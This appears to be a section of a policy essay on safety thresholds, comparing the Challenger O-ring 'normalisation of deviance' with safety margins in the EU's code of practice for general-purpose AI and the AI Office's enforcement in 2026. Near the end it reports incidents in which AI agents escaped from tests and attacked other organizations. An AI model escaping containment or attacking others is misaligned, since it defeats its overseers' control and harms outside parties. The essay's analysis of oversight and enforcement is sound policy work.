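Relaxing a threshold after repeated failures can also lead to disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the Space Shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through.

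The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but it eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated, ran tests and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage. They treated later damage as something they already understood, and when it got worse, they did more analysis and accepted the new level too. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, people mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. She rejected the common explanation that managers knowingly broke rules to stay on schedule.

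NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three for the O-rings in the space shuttle's booster joints, because erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius and an experiment had suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage was a full radius deep. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. He argued that the erosion was evidence that nobody understood the joint, so there was no reason to expect it to stop at a third next time.

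All the relaxed thresholds in the table are open to the same suspicion. The relief-valve owners repeatedly reported failed tests, stated each time that the reactor had been safe, and then asked for a different rule.

### Telling a revision from normalised failure

The usual conditions for a justified revision are new analysis, independent review and continued tracking of results. These need to be stricter to separate justified revisions from unjustified ones, because the O-rings met a version of all three conditions. Engineers calculated how far the rings could erode, several levels of management reviewed the boosters before each flight, and crews inspected the joints of recovered boosters afterward.

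*The analysis needs a limit that does not come from the failures themselves.* The pressure limit on a reactor vessel depends on the vessel's strength, not on when the valves open. Engineers can recalculate the peak pressure for valves that open late and may find it too high, as in one of TSTF's invented examples. The O-ring engineers relied heavily on the damage that earlier flights had survived, so each successful flight with worse damage seemed to support a looser limit. Knowing the cause of a deviation helps but may not be essential. Nobody could fully explain why Susquehanna's valves drifted low, but the NRC could still check what would happen if they opened 5% early.

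*The reviewers need their own information and the power to refuse.* Shuttle managers relied on summaries from the engineers who had already accepted the damage. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for how an organisation's division of work keeps people from seeing what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything. The NRC was independent enough to refuse a higher leakage limit in 1988, and it put Robert Beaton's objection to the relief-valve change on file.

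*The tracking needs to cover every unit, and someone must decide beforehand which result would end the revision.* The night before Challenger's launch, engineers argued that cold made the O-rings less safe. On their own, the flights with damage showed no clear link with temperature. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder. The forecast for Challenger was much colder than the temperature on any of those flights.

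A stopping rule must also bind the people who want to continue. After a space shuttle flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through one O-ring and damaged its backup. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, but the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it and did so for every later flight.

Susquehanna's change looks justified by this stricter test. The proposed group limits for relief valves are harder to judge. Owners reported drift for twenty years without fixing it, which is uncomfortably close to the pattern Vaughan described. The pressure analysis supports the new limits for the vessel, but not for the weakest discharge pipes.

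The A380's wing doesn't raise the same problem because Airbus strengthened it and EASA didn't change the threshold. The changes to AI capability thresholds lacked independent review because the companies approved them themselves, and nobody outside could have blocked a bad change. The new thresholds may still be better than the old ones.

Even the stricter test depends on people applying it honestly and carefully, which may not be enough, since the shuttle engineers were mostly honest and careful. The best safeguard is to write down in advance which results would be a reason to stop, because it is then harder to call those results normal.

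### The safety margin in the EU's code of practice

The EU's rules for AI include a margin but don't specify its size. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code from 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask each developer to define tiers for every large-scale risk that its model could create. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Under Measure 4.1 the developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". This margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and must allow for uncertainty about three things:

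- The source of the risk, for example because a model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment, for example because evaluators failed to draw out the model's full ability or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards, which someone might circumvent, disable or subvert.

This is a good list, and it covers the growth between tests and much of the measurement error that earlier examples had to allow for. But the measure contains no percentage, confidence level or formula, and the glossary defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for the purpose. The measure also doesn't specify whether the margin is the distance from a model's score to a tier or from the tier to the point where harm becomes likely.

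A developer could put numbers on much of it. In the earlier example, allowances for growth and random error put the threshold at 46 points. If a better scaffold might add 5 points, the threshold falls to 41. The full 5 points are subtracted because testing with a weaker scaffold always makes the model look less capable. Doubt about the safeguards needs a separate estimate, because it concerns how much harm a capable model could do and can't be expressed in points on this scale.

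The code also lets developers describe risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and no one can check the size of a margin between two such words.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out. The risks range from cyberattacks to biological weapons, tests go out of date within months, and a single figure for all of them would be as arbitrary as 1.5 was for aircraft. The EU could still ask each developer to state and explain its own figure, and the code comes close to doing so. Before release, a developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include "details of the safety margins incorporated" and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for calling the risk acceptable would no longer hold.

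That is close to the advance commitment that the O-ring decisions lacked. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model beyond its current highest tier, and update the report after serious incidents or near misses. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. The public sees less, because developers publish summaries only where necessary and can remove sensitive details.

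### How signatories apply it

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's precautionary decisions are the clearest public examples of using a margin, but neither company derived the size of its margin from a stated error. METR's (2025) outline of a framework based on the code likewise lists "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size.

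The AI Office has been more specific about *marginal-risk clauses*, which let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival's model already creates the same danger. Some company policies, including OpenAI's, contain them. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the Office said developers could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Without that limit, the whole industry could gradually relax its safeguards, with each company citing the previous one's release.

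The code also separates responsibilities inside a company, so the executive who monitors risk should not run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for dividing these roles. This separation can make it easier to challenge decisions internally, but both executives still work for the company that wants to release the model.

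### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

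The Office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents in which agents escaped from tests and attacked other organizations, because the incident reports did not give it an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the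 companies had changed their risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, although the decision might slip to January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

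Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The code's text favours a broad reading, because signatories promise to continue developing a model, and to release it, only if they have judged the risk acceptable.

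The reported questions concern incidents and monitoring more than the size of margins. To challenge a margin, the EU AI Office would need its own measurements to show that the margin was not "appropriate". Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the Office is enforcing definitions that developers partly wrote. She wants a public list of developers' choices, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. An open letter described by Uuk also criticizes relying on what developers declare, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

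The Office has started on this for cybersecurity by hiring a group led by the consultancy Capgemini to model risks and develop tests, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The group includes France's national metrology laboratory, whose field has long dealt with measurement error near a limit. Common tests would let the Office compare how far each model scores below the next tier, which it can't do while every developer uses its own scale.

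The code may also need to change faster than its drafters planned. In a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. But OpenAI's models went from a precautionary High rating in cybersecurity to a confirmed Critical one in about seven months.
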